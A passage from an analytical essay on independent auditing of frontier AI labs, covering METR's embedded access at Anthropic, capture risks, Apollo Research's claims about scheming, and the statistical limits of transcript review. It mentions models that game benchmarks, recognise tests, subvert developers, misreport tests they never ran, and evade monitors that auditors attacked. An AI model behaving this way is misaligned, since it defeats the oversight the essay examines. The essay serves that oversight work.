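In a hypothetical example, the company lists 40 incidents and the assessor finds 20, of which 8 are on the company's list. The estimated total is 40 × 20 / 8 = 100 incidents. The two searches found 52 different incidents between them, so about 48 remain undiscovered. If both sides used the same judge model, they would tend to miss the same incidents, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

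The method also fails if the company chooses which records the assessor may search and leaves out most of the relevant ones, as OpenAI at first did in the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators at OpenAI also could not run the models involved or analyse the training data. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to do both for serious incidents.

### From one report to an employee's laptop

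METR's recent work shows how much the depth of access varies. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of the three for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the report. The whole report takes about six hours to read at two minutes a page, so labour hardly limited the review, but a reviewer who has only the report can't tell what the company left out of it.

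Such reviews can still produce unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, using some non-public material. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the level of risk.

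Anthropic has since given METR far more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published the day after METR's proposal, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

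Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

METR had already obtained unusual access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

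| METR's engagement | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, including their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Had to approve the release of non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, published 20 October | The report alone | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
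| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published 5 November | Extensive non-public evidence | Could redact any non-public information |

The last row shows that deep access doesn't guarantee a detailed public report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

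Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from that assessment seems much broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have had separate terms. Either way, Anthropic could keep most of the best evidence private without a veto.

Companies have reason to be cautious, because each outside team with access to their secrets is another place those secrets could leak from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

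### The case for embedding, and the risk of capture

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify safety claims. Access to documents may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

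The audit of Claude Opus 4 supports his view, because an embedded auditor might have heard in casual conversation about the dataset missing from the model's safety training.

But Chiodo also thinks embedding compromises auditors, who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in the same article.

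METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

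People in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that former employees of the companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Both points are fair, but they mean an audit team can seldom add expertise without also adding personal ties to the companies. METR, for example, recently hired someone from Anthropic who presumably understands the company's systems well and has friends there.

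The auditors' lack of authority is a more serious problem than friendship. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. A bank can't send those inspectors home, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The Illinois law reduces this weakness somewhat, because a company there can't choose to have no audit.

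An embedded auditor may also see slightly different behavior from a model than customers do. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that models adapt to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies and reasoned for longer and more critically. An auditor who queries a model from a company account should therefore repeat the tests as an ordinary customer.

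### Whether anyone can verify a safety claim yet

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks verification and auditing are valuable aims, but that people discuss them as if the science were more advanced than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that an auditor can verify only a claim precise enough to be wrong. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general for that, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Auditing methods are also unsettled. A model that does well on an alignment benchmark may be safe, or its training may have taught it to game the benchmark.

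Cotra concludes that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about what makes a model dangerous, test them in many ways, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. This is close to an explanatory audit, but it focuses more on the risk from the whole company than on one model's behaviour.

There are three arguments for publishing. Competitors find it difficult to share details privately, so publication is the main way they learn which safety methods work. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast. Finally, it exposes auditors to criticism, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

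Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a design based on verifying or falsifying companies' safety claims. The next day, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a company should be able to make about whether its models subvert their developers, and each claim is easier to disprove than to confirm.

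| Apollo Research's claim | What would disprove it | Why it is hard to confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which subversion scored well | Training may reward it indirectly, through a related habit |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | A test in which it does | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One transcript | Reviewers miss some cases |
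| Subversive reasoning would be detected | A case that the monitors missed | Nobody can count the cases that left no trace |

The third claim shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen transcripts with recall r and finds no subversion. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

3 / (nr).

With 10,000 transcripts and 80% recall, the limit is 3 / 8,000, or 0.0375%. If the company has a million transcripts, up to 375 could still contain an attempt. Reading all of them would help, but a judge with 80% recall would still miss one attempt in five, so no audit of this kind can establish that attempts never happen.

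Disproving a claim is more practical, and auditors already do something similar. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research successfully did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. Neither project needed a mature science of AI risk. Companies that know outsiders will test their claims also have a reason to state them precisely, which would supply part of what Cotra says is missing.

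Cotra's case for publishing evidence is harder to answer. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside scientists would be most useful on that kind of evidence, but they can't see it. Cotra admits that perfect transparency is impossible, and the Hugging Face report itself included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code.

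### People, money and computing

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of qualified auditors, but recent teams have been small. Six people from METR are working inside Anthropic, three investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one or two carried out each test of the monitoring systems. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By that standard, six people are far too few for a company of Anthropic's size.

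Wages are not the main obstacle. If each of the accord's six signatories had six embedded auditors, the 36 auditors would cost about $10.4 million a year, at 1,920 hours each and $150 an hour. An investigation like the $400,000 one at OpenAI, repeated at each company every three months, would add $9.6 million a year in computing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would cover both for more than three years. METR has other work to fund, but donors could raise roughly the amount needed.

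Finding 36 people is harder than paying them. The companies compete for the same skills, and most of the experienced candidates have worked for one of them or know people who do. Larger contractors could supply staff, and Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

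Who funds an auditor also affects its independence. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, although it accepts access and computing credits from them. The six companies have promised to "hire" an auditor, which suggests that they would pay it. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Donors can have their own preferences, and some White House officials already consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies.

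### Which limit is tightest

Access, including permission to publish, is currently the tightest limit on audits at these few companies. OpenAI's third batch of transcripts changed the conclusions of the Hugging Face investigation more than the extra computing did, and the November assessment lost most of its best public evidence to redaction. More staff or faster models would not have solved either problem. If audits spread to all six companies and then to smaller ones, the shortage of people would probably become the tightest limit.

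Automation can ease that shortage. Agents can read transcripts, draft tests and search for incidents missing from a company's record, so an embedded team of six could cover much more than it could without them. Agents can't replace conversations with staff about what went wrong in training, and people still have to decide which of the agents' findings are right.

Automation might also help a little with access. A company may be more willing to let an agent search confidential records on the company's computers and release only the answers than to hand the records over. But the company would control the computers and probably the model running the agent, so the auditor would have to check that nobody had tampered with either.

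Automation could make auditors less independent, because the most capable models for this work come from the companies under audit. This was already a problem in the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor can use a competitor's model if the company allows it, but the competitor has interests too. Automation also doesn't give an auditor the right to stay after the company asks it to leave.

### What reaches model users

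A hospital or software firm that uses a model sees only what the AI company and its auditors publish. Much of that concerns catastrophic risks, such as models subverting their developers or speeding up AI research. An audit could clear a model on all of these risks without explaining why a hospital's chatbot tells some patients with chest pain to wait.

Reports of specific failures are more useful. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months and rules for future disclosures. The framework is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that such disclosures depend on the companies' goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough. Illinois has rules on publishing audit results, but a published result can be a short statement that the company complied.

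Model users can spend less on their own audits when an outside auditor publishes its evidence as well as its conclusion. If the auditor says only that the risk is low, a software firm that wants to audit the model for its own purposes has to start from nothing. Transcripts in which the model reported tests it had never run, along with the circumstances, would give the firm a hypothesis. It could then build a test from its own work with tools that need no special access. In the cost formula, the published evidence reduces the search cost s, which was the largest expense for the teams that looked for a hidden objective. One good public example could save thousands of firms that expense, provided the model they use still behaves like the one the auditor saw.
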